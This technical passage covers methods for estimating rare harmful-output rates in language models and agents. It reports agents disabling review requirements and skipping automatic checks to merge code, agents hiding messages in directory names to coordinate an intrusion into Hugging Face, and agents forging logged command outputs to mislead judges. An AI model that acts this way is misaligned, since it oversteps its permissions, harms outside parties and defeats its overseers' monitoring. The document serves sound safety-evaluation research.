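The main experiment used the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT that contain no jailbreak, meaning no wording designed to get around safeguards. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 replies to each request from each of five models. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and a reply counted as harmful at 0.75 or above. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply, first when the model always chose its most likely next token and then after 10,000 samples.

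| Model | One reply, likeliest tokens | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 10,000 samples also gave a reference rate for each request. The team tuned one proposal per model on a tenth of the requests, used it to draw 1,000 replies to each request, and found that most of the weighted estimates agreed with the reference rates. The team claims that importance sampling matches the reference with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain 0.05 harmful replies on average.

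The claim is well supported for rates around 1 in 100 and much less so at 1 in 10,000. At the lower rate, the reference is based on one harmful reply on average and has a relative error of 100%, so a steered estimate could agree with it and still be badly wrong. The team acknowledges that the reference is unreliable for the rarest cases. It also excluded requests whose reference was zero, which further distorts the comparison. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, the reference will be zero about 90% of the time, and those cases are dropped. In the cases that remain, it will be at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times too high.

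The team also estimated how often two of the models flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 ordinary questions for each trait and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive Monte Carlo at every sample size. It helped more with flattery, which was rarer than inventing facts.

Because the estimates took less computation, the team could measure how much the wording of a request matters. It had another model, Grok-3, write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests. The estimated rates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Phi-4 was about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewording. The team had no independent check on estimates as small as 1 in a million, but it did test whether the worst rewordings were really worse. For 100 requests, it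 sampled 100 replies each from the unsteered model. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings, and Phi-4 to 5% and 31%.

A failure rate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the rate across users. Angell and colleagues used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst rates among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. A random split puts rewordings of nearly every request in both groups, so the test shows that the estimates carry over to new wordings of the same requests but doesn't show whether they carry over to new requests.

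### Steered failures compared with real ones

An unbiased estimate is useful only if the proposal fails in roughly the ways the original does. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PosteriorBench*. They sampled a billion replies of at most 50 tokens from Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, and picked out those matching simple text patterns, such as a swear word or a mention of ChatGPT. This gave them 21 tasks with known failure rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and real examples of each failure.

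They measured the gap between steered and genuine failures with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that two models give to the same texts. They measured it among failures only, so that a proposal is not penalised for failing often. Identical models have a divergence of 0. On one task about swearing, the divergence on the steered model's own failures was 47. A typical steered failure was therefore about 10^20 times more likely among the steered model's failures than among the original model's, and its weight was practically zero. These steered replies were strings of invented words that included a swear word. On the original model's failures, the divergence was at the scoring limit of 50, so the steered model would almost never have written them.

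Xun and colleagues' test differs from that of Angell and colleagues in that they chose the steering settings separately for each task, with a different rule, and steering toward a swear word may be harder than steering away from refusal. How well steering worked depended more on the behaviour than on its rarity. Xun and colleagues also let the original model help generate the early tokens and finish the reply, much as Angell and colleagues do, and this brought the proposals closer to the original model for every method they combined it with. They confirmed that proposals with a lower divergence give more accurate estimates of the failure rate.

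Two further tasks allowed replies of up to 2,048 tokens and used a model as the judge. The unwanted behaviours occurred 2 to 9 times in 10,000 replies, so they were not especially rare, but every method did worse on these tasks than on the short ones. One reason is that the divergence adds up over the tokens of a reply.

### Why long runs break the method

The weight of a run is a product with one factor for each token the agent wrote. Small differences between the two models therefore compound. The usual measure of the damage is the *effective sample size*,

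(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which equals the number of runs if all the weights are equal and approaches 1 if a single run carries nearly all the weight.

Suppose that the logarithm of p/q varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.05, so that the two models typically disagree about a token's probability by 5%, and that the tokens are independent. After T tokens, the logarithm of the weight has a standard deviation of 0.05√T and is close to normally distributed. For such weights, the effective sample size is on average a share

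e^(−0.0025 T)

of the number of runs, provided there are enough runs. The share is 78% after 100 tokens and about 1 in 72 billion after 10,000.

The next table shows the effect for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, assuming the proposal fails in 10% of its runs and the 5% disagreements are independent of whether a run fails. Naive Monte Carlo needs 10 million runs for a relative error of 10%.

| Tokens the agent writes | Effective share of runs | Runs needed for 10% error |
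|---|---|---|
| 100 | 78% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 8% | 12,000 |
| 3,700 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 72 billion | 72 trillion |

Beyond about 3,700 tokens, importance sampling is worse than running the original agent. The agents that Bjarnason and colleagues studied used about 426,000 tokens per run. Some of these may have been text the agents read, which does not affect the importance weight, but if they wrote only 1 token in 40, they still wrote more than 10,000 per run.

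The 5% assumption is optimistic. The steered replies about swearing had a divergence of nearly 1 per token, several hundred times what that assumption implies. Real log-ratios are also correlated, because steering pushes the text the same way at every token, and this correlation makes the weights vary more. But agents have no real choice about many of the tokens they write, such as those in a file name they have just read, and on those the two models may agree almost exactly.

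A tester may not notice the collapse, because the estimate will usually be too low rather than wildly scattered. In the 10,000-token case, the typical weight is about 270,000 times smaller than the average weight. A test with 1,000 failures would usually give an estimate less than a third of the true rate. The effective sample size calculated from those failures would be a handful, which is a warning but cannot show how bad the problem is, because the calculated value can never be less than 1.

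The effective sample size can also be high when the proposal misses one of the ways an agent fails. Suppose half of an agent's failures come from a mistaken delete command and half from a faulty script, and the proposal makes only the delete command more common. If all the failures in the test come from the command, their weights may be nearly equal. The effective sample size is then close to the number of failures, but the estimate is about half the true rate.

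The tester can limit the loss by choosing at random, before each run, whether to use the original model, say with probability 0.1, or the steered one. The weight becomes P/(0.1 P + 0.9 Q), which is never more than 10, so at worst the tester needs ten times as many runs as naive Monte Carlo. Mixing the two models at each token instead gives a much weaker guarantee. With equal shares, each token's ratio is at most 2, but the product over 50 tokens can be as large as 2^50, or about 10^15.

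### Steering only a few decisions

Importance sampling can in principle work on runs of any length. The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does, and every run would then have a weight equal to the failure rate, whatever its length. Problems arise when the steered and original models assign different probabilities to thousands of tokens that have nothing to do with the failure.

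A tester can avoid most of them by steering at only a few decisions and letting the original model write everything else. This extends Angell and colleagues' switching method to an agent. If the tester steers three outputs of 50 tokens each in a run of 31 tool calls, the effective share under the 5% assumption is e^(−0.375), or 69%, however long the rest of the run is. As with forking, the rule for when to steer must depend only on what has happened so far, such as whether the agent is about to send a command to a live system.

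The tester has to know which decisions matter. In the earlier example, nearly all the failures come from the 1% of administrator sessions where an outdated note has convinced the agent that the live database is a test copy. Suppose the tester steers only the decision to delete, so that an agent that knows the database is live deletes it half the time instead of 1 time in 10,000, and each such deletion gets a weight of 1/5,000. In 100 runs, about ten agents will open a session, and usually none of them will hold the mistaken belief. The estimate will then be about 1 in 100,000, when the true rate is 51 in 100,000. The steered model produces plenty of deletions, but nearly all are of a kind the original agent almost never commits.

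Steering the model at the step where the agent reads the note would solve this, but a tester who already knew the note mattered could simply fix it.

Steering can also start from a snapshot. The tester runs the original agent until it reaches a near-miss state, then forks runs from a snapshot of that state using a steered model and weights only the tokens written after the fork. The estimate is the share of original runs that reach the state times the average weighted failure rate of the forks. This shortens the steered part of the run but has the same blind spot if the decision that mattered came before the snapshot.

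### Weights on whole actions

Most of the tokens an agent writes are reasoning, and the same action can follow from very many different chains of reasoning. A weight on tokens penalises the proposal for every difference in wording, even when the action is the same. A weight on the action alone would avoid this. If r is the reasoning and a the action, the original model chooses a with probability

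p(a | C) = Σ p(r | C) × p(a | C, r), summed over all possible r,

and the weight of the step would be p(a | C)/q(a | C). This weight is the average of the token-level weights over all the reasoning that the proposal might have produced before that action, so it cannot vary more than they do. Under the 5% assumption, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would on their own cut the effective share to 8%, and averaging would remove that loss.

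The tester can't compute this sum exactly, because there are too many possible chains of reasoning to list. The tester can estimate it by sampling chains from the original model and averaging p(a | C, r) over them. But if the agent deletes the database only after a line of reasoning that occurs 1 time in 10,000, the tester will need tens of thousands of samples to find it at every step of every run, which is the original rare-event problem again. The tester also has to estimate the proposal's probability q(a | C) by sampling, and because q(a | C) is in the denominator, an error in it biases the final estimate even if the error is zero on average.

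Action weights also assume that later steps don't depend on the reasoning. In many agent programs the reasoning stays in the context and affects everything the agent does next, so two runs with the same actions but different reasoning are in different states. For models that reason before they answer, Angell and colleagues propose including the reasoning in the weight and letting the judge look only at the answer. This is correct, but the weight then covers every token of the reasoning.

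The tester could instead let the original model write the reasoning and steer only the action that follows. The weight is then p(a | C, r)/q(a | C, r), where r is the sampled reasoning, and is easy to calculate. This proposal can make an agent act against its reasoning, but it does not make mistaken reasoning more common.

### Resampling while the model writes

*Sequential Monte Carlo* keeps the weights from drifting too far apart by resampling unfinished texts. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adapts a version of it to language models. This version uses a *twist function*, ψ, which scores each unfinished text by how likely it is to end in the target behaviour. For a yes-or-no failure, the method works as follows.

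1. Start N copies of the prompt and let the proposal write one token in each.
2. Give each text the weight (p/q) × (ψ now / ψ before the token), with ψ equal to 1 for the bare prompt.
3. Record the average weight, then draw N texts with replacement, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and continue from these.
4. Repeat until the texts are complete. At the last token, use the judge's verdict, 1 or 0, in place of ψ.
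5. Multiply the recorded averages to get the estimate.

Each value of ψ multiplies the weight at one token and divides it at the next, so it cancels by the end. The estimate is therefore unbiased for any ψ, just as Weighted Ensemble is unbiased for any bins. Zhao and colleagues note that the tester can let the weights accumulate and resample only when the effective sample size has fallen too low.

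Resampling changes the estimate from an average of products to a product of averages, as in splitting, so its relative variance grows roughly in proportion to length instead of exponentially. With 1,000 copies of a 10,000-token run, the same 5% disagreements, and resampling every 100 tokens, each stage has a relative variance of (e^0.25 − 1)/1,000, and the hundred stages together give a relative error of about 17% from this source.

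That figure leaves out the failures themselves. Resampling by p/q alone would discard the steered texts and keep those the original model would have written, making failures rare again. The twist function ψ therefore has to give more weight to texts that are heading for failure. The best ψ is the value function. If the proposal also draws each token in proportion to p × ψ, as Zhao and colleagues recommend, the first average equals the failure rate, every later one equals 1, and a single run gives the exact answer.

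The true value function can't be computed in practice, so Zhao and colleagues train a network to approximate it. They used the method to generate toxic stories, reviews with a chosen sentiment and missing passages of text, not to estimate failure rates of agents. When Xun and colleagues trained twist functions with only a yes-or-no label for each reply, the result was no better than ordinary fine-tuning on the failures that direct sampling had found. At small budgets the training mostly didn't work, because there were too few failures to learn from.

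Adaptive Multilevel Twisted SMC, published in 2026 by the Tulane group behind the Weighted Ensemble experiments, addresses this shortage. As Xun and colleagues describe it, the method trains the twist function in stages, first on texts that a classifier scores moderately high, which are common enough to sample, and then on texts with higher and higher scores. This applies the levels of splitting to training the proposal. Xun and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because it needs a score that rises before the failure occurs. They argue that most unwanted behaviour gives no such signal, since an agent either tries to break into a website or does not.

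For an agent, resampling needs snapshots, as splitting does. If the tester resamples after every tool call, 1,000 copies of a 31-call run take about 30,000 restores. Tests so far give no reason to expect a large enough advantage over plain splitting to justify training a twist function. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, Weighted Ensemble had smaller errors on harmful replies than the steered proposals of Angell and colleagues, which are listed there as LMTailRisk.

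## Training a proposal model, and extrapolating from a less safe one

Activation steering pushes a model in the same direction at every token it writes, and the steered model may then fail in ways the original almost never does. Yang and colleagues instead train a proposal model with Iterative Unalignment, which adjusts the original model's parameters until the rare event is common. The tester then samples from the adjusted model and applies the usual importance weights to its outputs. Logit Path Extrapolation measures how often mixtures of the original model and a less safe variant fail, then extrapolates the trend to the original, without using importance weights.

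### How Iterative Unalignment trains a proposal

Let r be the share of the proposal's outputs that fail. Let D be the chi-square divergence between the original model's failures and the proposal's, which is zero if the proposal has made every failure more likely by the same factor and grows as the factors diverge. With N samples,

relative variance = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

Training therefore has to raise r and keep D small. Whether an output failed is useless as a training signal at first because nearly every output gets a 0. Yang and colleagues instead use a *differentiable surrogate*, a number computed from the model's token probabilities that changes smoothly with the parameters. If the event is that a certain word appears, the surrogate is the model's log-probability for that word, averaged over all positions in the output. This provides a training signal even when the word never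 appears.

The surrogate only guides training. The judge still decides which outputs count as failures, so a crude surrogate does not bias the estimate. A surrogate that is too broad wastes samples on harmless outputs, but one that is too narrow is worse, because the proposal then undersamples some routes to failure.

A penalty keeps the proposal close to the original model. It is the KL divergence of the proposal's next-token probabilities from the original's, summed over every position in the output. D is hard to penalise directly because the proposal seldom produces the failures that contribute most to it, so a batch of samples usually misses them.

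The procedure is as follows.

1. Draw 128 outputs from the current proposal.
2. Adjust the parameters slightly to increase the surrogate minus λ times the penalty, where λ sets the penalty's strength.
3. Compute the effective sample size as a share of the outputs. If the share is below a target, raise λ, and if it is above, lower λ.
4. After 300 rounds, freeze the proposal and draw fresh outputs for the estimate.

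If λ is too small, the proposal settles on a few easy ways of producing the event, and if it is too large, the event stays rare. The target is an effective share of 0.5% of the whole batch until a tenth of the batch shows the event, and 10% of the failed outputs alone after that. A batch of 128 outputs can't have an effective share below 1/128, or 0.78%, so in the early rounds λ can only fall, however uneven the weights are. The second target responds to uneven weights, but only to those of the failures in the batch.

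### Tests on events down to one in a billion

The tests covered 319 combinations of model, output length and event. In 246 of them, the event was a chosen token appearing in the output, and in 63 it was a classifier rating the text as profane. In the other ten, three words had to appear, either in a set order or in any order. GPT-2 Small generated 10, 30 or 50 tokens, and Gemma-2 generated 10.

Estimates for the token events can be checked unusually well against references computed without the proposal. Until a token first appears in an output, the original model gives it some probability at each position, and the sum of these probabilities is an unbiased estimate of the event's rate. Every ordinary output therefore provides evidence about every token, including tokens it does not contain. From about a million outputs, Yang and colleagues obtained a reference rate of about 4 in a billion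 for the rarest GPT-2 event at 50 tokens, with a relative error of 0.74%.

The table shows how many outputs each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. Naive Monte Carlo needs about 3/p outputs, since with fewer, more than one in twenty of its estimates would be zero. The last column includes training time. Figures for single tokens are averages over ten events.

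| Event in GPT-2 Small | Rate | Naive Monte Carlo | Iterative Unalignment, after training | Compute saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three words in order, 10 tokens | 1 in 9,700 | 29,000 | 256 | 0.42 |
| Three words in order, 10 tokens | 1 in 33,000 | 99,000 | 256 | 1.4 |
| Three words in order, 10 tokens | 1 in 800,000 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 |
| Three words in any order, 10 tokens | 1 in 270,000 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 |
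| One token, 10 tokens | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 |
| One token, 50 tokens | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 |

Training the proposal model takes a fixed amount of compute, so the method saves compute only for rare events. For single tokens in 10-token outputs, training took 213 seconds on one GPU, and drawing 349 outputs then took about two seconds. For the three-word events, naive Monte Carlo needed less compute than the method at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and slightly more at 1 in 33,000. For single tokens with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million, the saving stayed above a factor of 800 at all three output lengths, even when 95% of estimates had to be within a factor of about three of the true rate.

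With 128 outputs per estimate, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 15, over 60 GPT-2 events rarer than 1 in 10 million. If the estimate is 1 in 100 million, the true rate could easily be 1 in 7 million. If D were at its training target of 9 and 30% of the proposal's outputs failed, 128 outputs would give a relative error of only about 50%. The measured errors are much larger, presumably because the training batches didn't include failures with very large weights.

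The method saved less on events that can happen in many ways. It needed up to 196 times fewer outputs than naive Monte Carlo for three words in any order, compared with up to 2,090 times fewer for three words in a set order. It also needed about four times as many outputs for Gemma-2 as for GPT-2 on comparable single-token events. When Yang and colleagues trained a steering vector in the same way instead of the model's parameters, the savings shrank faster as the accuracy standard became stricter. This is some evidence that steering is too inflexible to imitate the original model's failures closely.

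### What the method would need for agents

The tests use short texts and no tools, and their surrogates closely match the events. For an agent that gains elevated permissions and then destroys data, Yang and colleagues suggest a surrogate based on the delete command, which the agent has to issue whatever else it does. This surrogate covers only part of the event, and they tested a small version of that mismatch with words. A proposal trained to produce one word was most accurate when the event was that word appearing, and its errors grew when the event also required other words or allowed alternatives.

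A surrogate based on the delete command would miss agents that destroy data through a faulty script, and the penalty cannot recover those failures.

The training step has another weakness for agents. It treats the sampled text as fixed and raises the probability of the target at each position, so it gives no direct credit to an earlier token for leading to a situation where the target becomes likely. This is harmless when the event is a word that could appear anywhere. In the example of the outdated note, however, the training would have the same weakness as steering only the decision to delete.

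Training used 38,400 outputs per event. At 426,000 tokens per agent run, the same number of runs would take about 16 billion tokens, far fewer than the 4 trillion that naive Monte Carlo needs for a rate of 1 in 100,000. The larger doubt is whether the importance weights would remain usable for runs hundreds of times longer than any tested. Savings held up for outputs of 10 to 50 tokens, but that is little evidence that they would at 10,000. Only a developer, or someone testing an open model, can train the parameters.

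### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Francisco Pernice and Santiago Aranguri introduced Logit Path Extrapolation in 2026. Developers often have a version of their model with less safety training, in which harmful behaviour is common. The method mixes the two versions' *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities:

mixed logits = α × original + (1 − α) × less safe variant.

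At α = 1 the mixture is the original model, and at α = 0 it is the variant. An earlier technique, Goodfire's *model diff amplification*, takes a model's logits after some training and adds a multiple of the change that the training made. This exaggerates the effects of the training and makes rare behaviour easier to observe. Pernice and Aranguri interpolate between two models to estimate a rate.

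1. Starting at α = 0.95, move towards the variant in steps of 0.05 and draw 10 replies at each mixture, until at least half of them comply with the harmful request.
2. From there, move back towards the original and draw up to 100 replies at each mixture, until one produces no compliant reply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate against α, and extend it to α = 1.

The straight line is an empirical finding, but it should hold in a simple case. If compliance depends on one choice between two tokens, mixing the logits makes the log odds of compliance exactly linear in α. When compliance is rare, the odds almost equal the probability, so the log rate is nearly linear too. The log rate flattens as the rate approaches 100%, which is why the method fits only rates below 50%.

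A failure that depends on two decisions can make the line curve. Suppose the original agent skips a backup check 0.67% of the time and the variant 99.3%. After skipping it, the original deletes the database 1 time in 22,000 and the variant half the time. The mixture then fails in 11% of runs at α = 0.2 and in 1.3% at α = 0.4. A line through these two points gives a failure rate of about 2 in 100,000 for the original, but the true rate is 3 in 10 million. The estimate is nearly 70 times too high because the mixture still skips the check most of the time at both measured points, and the rate of skipping falls steeply only at higher α.

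Extrapolating also magnifies random error. If 10 of 100 replies comply at α = 0.6 and 1 of 100 at α = 0.7, the estimate at α = 1 is 1 in 100,000. One more compliant reply at 0.7 would raise it to 16 in 100,000. Pernice and Aranguri reduce this error by fitting the line to more points, using mixtures 0.05 apart.

### The 30-fold saving

The extrapolation method was tested on Qwen 3 4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, and a version of it with the refusal direction removed. The test data included 100,000 replies from the original model to each of 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety test. Only requests that the original model refused 100 times out of 100 were kept, and these were divided into requests it complied with at least once in 100,000 replies and requests it never complied with. Each method's score was the chance that it gives a higher estimate to a random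 request from the first group than to one from the second. Extrapolation matched naive Monte Carlo's score with up to 30 times fewer replies.

This saving applies to ranking requests, and the score would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. Pernice and Aranguri show the fitted lines for some requests but give no overall figure for how far the estimated rates are from the measured ones. A developer could use the result to decide which requests to investigate first, but not yet to state a failure rate.

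Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test, but the test used the less safe variant as the proposal, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use to keep a proposal close to the original model.

A reader objected that the variant may fail in different ways from the original. Suppose the original model insults users with one word 1 time in 100,000 and with another 1 time in a million, and the variant uses only the second word, very often. Mixing in more of the variant makes the second word more common but leaves the first as rare as before. Where insults are common enough to measure, they all use the second word. The extrapolated line therefore ends at 1 in a million, about one-eleventh of the true rate.

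The same reader suggested capping how many times more likely any token can be under the mixture than under the original. Pernice and Aranguri welcomed the idea but replied that it has more to do with importance sampling, since it is a way of choosing a distribution to sample from. That describes the remedy fairly but does not answer the objection. They do acknowledge that the method requires a second model in which the behaviour is more common, and that the linear trend may not hold in other settings.

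*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reduces the measurements to a single batch at one mixture. The slope of the log failure rate there equals the average, over the failed outputs, of how fast each output's log-probability changes along the path, which can be computed from the token probabilities recorded during generation. The method then extrapolates along the tangent at this point. If the curve has curvature c, the tangent misses the log rate by about ½cd² at a distance d. With a curvature of 4, the estimated failure rate is off by a factor of 1.6 at a distance of 0.5 and 7.4 at a distance of 1.

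### Forecasting the worst of many queries

Jones and colleagues keep the model fixed and extrapolate over the number of queries. They estimate each test query's elicitation probability p and convert it to the score −ln(−ln p). Extreme-value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls linearly with that score. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to higher ones.

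In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln p by a constant, where p is the elicitation probability of the worst query. Suppose p is 0.01% for the worst query in 100 and 0.1% for the worst in 1,000. The constant is then 0.75, and the forecast for p is 0.56% for the worst in 10,000 and 2.1% for the worst in 100,000.

They tested this with model-written queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of the tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which can be computed in a single pass through the model. Forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the settings tested, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The forecast was too low, which is the worse error for safety testing, 34% of the time, compared with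 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

The forecasts extend up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and they assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when users change what they ask. The probability of a single sentence also can't represent an agent's failure, so a tester would need many runs of each task to obtain the scores.

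### Weighting and extrapolation

Importance sampling can be unbiased because its weights are computed from known token probabilities. Extrapolation has no such guarantee, because it assumes that a trend continues into a range where nobody has measured it. In the example of the insults, importance sampling from the less safe variant would usually give the same wrong answer as the extrapolated line, 1 in a million. But if the tester kept sampling, the missing word would eventually appear with a huge weight and correct the average. More replies at the measured mixtures would only make the line's wrong estimate more precise.

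In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with extrapolation on small models and single-token outputs. One of their extrapolation methods fits a bell curve to the gap between the highest logit and the target token's logit, then uses the curve to estimate how often the gap would close. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling tended to be more accurate. Pernice and Aranguri found extrapolation more accurate, but for longer replies, with an untuned proposal and a score for ranking.

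Extrapolation might work better for long agent runs, because a tester could run a mixed agent through a whole task and count failures without computing importance weights. Differences between the models over thousands of irrelevant tokens would then not multiply and make the estimate useless. Pernice and Aranguri say their procedure works with any pass-or-fail check, including one on a conversation of several turns, but they tested it only on single replies. An agent's failure usually takes several decisions, as in the backup example, which makes the line more likely to bend.

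## Conditions that language-model agents can violate

The walker on a line was easy to test because it moved one position at a time, it was clear whether it had reached 20, a single number recorded its whole state, and it behaved the same way in every run. An AI agent may lack all four properties. How much this matters depends on the method, because different methods require different properties.

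| Method | Does it need failure to approach by stages? | What the tester has to save | Runs that the judge examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Monte Carlo | No | Nothing | All |
| New replies in real conversations | No | The conversation | All |
| Milestone estimates and fixed-effort splitting | Yes | The whole system at each level | Those that reach the last level |
| Weighted Ensemble | Yes | The unfinished text or, for an agent, the whole system | All |
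| Subset simulation | Yes, as samples change slightly | Finished samples | Those in the last set |
| Importance sampling | No, but the proposal has to produce the failure | Nothing | All |
| Extrapolation from a less safe variant | No, but the trend has to continue | Nothing | All, at mixtures where failure is common |

### Failures without near misses

For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research group Transluce searched 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for misbehaviour. In one case, an agent had proposed a code change that needed an approving review. Once the automatic checks had passed, it switched off the review requirement, merged its own code into the main branch and switched the requirement back on. A tester could place splitting levels at the proposal, the passed checks and the disabled review requirement. Another case had no such obvious steps before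 the violation. A user asked an agent to submit some code, and on its first attempt to save the code the agent added an option that skips the project's automatic checks. No check had blocked it, and its reasoning did not mention the checks.

In the second case, a progress score can't distinguish runs that will skip the checks from other runs until the agent writes the command. The value function stays near the overall failure rate and then jumps to 1, so forks from an earlier point fail no more often than runs from the start. The tester could fork just before the command and stop each fork after one response, which takes about 1/31 of the compute of an average run if all steps use the same amount. At a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, estimating the rate with a 10% error would still take 10 million forks, which use as much compute as about 320,000 full runs.

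If a failure like this is one option in one command, the tester can pause ordinary runs at that command and read off the probability that the model gives to the option, instead of waiting for the failure to occur. Yang and colleagues obtained their reference rates for single words in much this way. The average of the option's probability over 1,000 runs estimates the failure rate even if none of the runs fails, but it will usually be too low if nearly all the risk comes from a few unusual contexts.

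A rare cue in the task is harder to deal with. Suppose an agent deletes data whenever a task contains a certain phrase, the phrase occurs in 1 task in 100,000, and the agent never fails otherwise. Every fork of a run without the phrase ends safely. A tester who runs 10,000 tasks and forks each one 100 times can see a million safe endings, but the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is still 3 in 10,000, because the test sampled only 10,000 tasks. Steering the model doesn't help, since it doesn't change which tasks arrive.

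For a model that behaves badly only in particular circumstances, an estimate of zero therefore covers only the circumstances in the test. The best remedy is to list the circumstances that might matter, test within each one, and multiply each failure rate by how often the circumstance arises in use, although the list will include only circumstances that somebody has thought of. The choice of circumstances can make a large difference. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and datasets. The agents had found a way to exchange messages, and according to OpenAI's technical report, 93% of the tasks they discussed were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. A tester who had removed the unsolved tasks first would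 have seen very little of this behaviour.

### Judge errors at low rates

Suppose an agent fails once in 100,000 runs, and the judge catches every failure but also flags 1 harmless run in 1,000. 100,000 runs will produce about one failure and 100 false alarms, so about 99% of the flags are false and the estimated failure rate is about 100 times too high.

Judges of long agent runs may do worse than that. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the July incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. For METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to search about 1,300 transcripts for agents that had considered alerting a human. The model returned ten cases, of which three to six were real. If each mistake came from a different transcript, the false-alarm rate was 0.3% to 0.5%.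 A search for tampered transcripts missed several cases the investigators already knew about.

Showing with 95% confidence that a judge's false-alarm rate is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million harmless runs without a false alarm. Transluce tried its judge on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read the cases it had flagged as severe, compared its verdicts with a small hand-labelled set and had a second model argue against each severe flag. These checks are reasonable for behaviours that occur in about 2% of sessions, but 100 sessions without a false alarm would only show that the rate is below about 3%. Requiring two judges to agree reduces false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless runs and their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless run only about once in a million runs. But two language models reading the same transcript will often make the same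 mistake, so the real reduction is smaller.

Splitting reduces the effect of the judge's false alarms if the last level is close enough to failure that many forks from it fail. If 10% of those forks fail, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 raises the measured rate to 10.09%, a relative error of about 1%. In the earlier example, only 1 in 1,000 agents with administrator rights destroyed data, so the same judge would roughly double the estimate.

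This relief depends on never asking the judge about runs that dropped out at earlier levels. But failures that skip a level occur in those runs, and the remedy for them, giving every failed run the maximum score, requires judging every run. Among 10,000 first-stage runs, the judge would raise about ten false alarms, which would add about 1 in 1,000 to the estimate, 100 times the true rate. The tester should read the flagged transcripts by hand, since there would be only about ten.

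Importance sampling has the same weakness, because it gives an unbiased estimate of how often the judge flags a run, including false alarms. A harmless run typically has a weight near 1, whereas a real failure in the earlier example had a weight of 1/10,000. One false alarm in 1,000 runs can therefore outweigh all the real failures together. The tester should read the flagged runs with the largest weights first, but should not discard them without checking, because a real failure by a neglected route also has a large weight.

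Any progress score leaves the estimate unbiased as long as the tester uses the same score throughout, so errors in the score only waste forks. Suppose 1 run in 100 opens an administrator session, and the score mistakenly registers a session in another 1 in 100. Twice as many runs cross the level, but their forks fail half as often, so the product of the two rates is the same. If the tester notices the false sessions and forks only the runs with real ones, but still multiplies by the 2% that crossed, the estimate is twice the true rate.

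Missed crossings bias the estimate if the missed runs drop out and nobody checks whether they fail later. If the score misses a tenth of the remaining dangerous runs at each of five levels, the final estimate is 41% too low.

An agent can also mislead the judge on purpose. During the July incident, agents learned to replace a command's recorded output with their own text. METR found such forgeries, all of them small experiments, in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. OpenAI reports that no attempt it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since OpenAI had supplied the transcripts that contained the forged outputs. If forgery is more common in runs that fail, a judge that reads only transcripts will miss failures more often than its average accuracy suggests. When a failure leaves a trace, such as a missing table,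 it is safer to inspect the database directly with a program outside the agent's reach.

### Failures between agents

In the July incident, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, but they all installed software through one shared package repository. An agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages there in directory names. According to METR, about 1,200 agents found this message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to more than 90% after one agent showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. No one could have predicted this jump from a snapshot of a single agent, because it depended on what another agent had posted.

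When estimating how often such an attack happens, the whole experiment counts as one run with one failure, because the 700 participants are not independent cases.

METR does not report re-running the incident from saved states. Its investigators could not query the model behind most of the activity because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. The agreed scope of the investigation also excluded whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which investigators might have learned by branching from the saved runs. OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure and ran its reviewing model over recorded runs.

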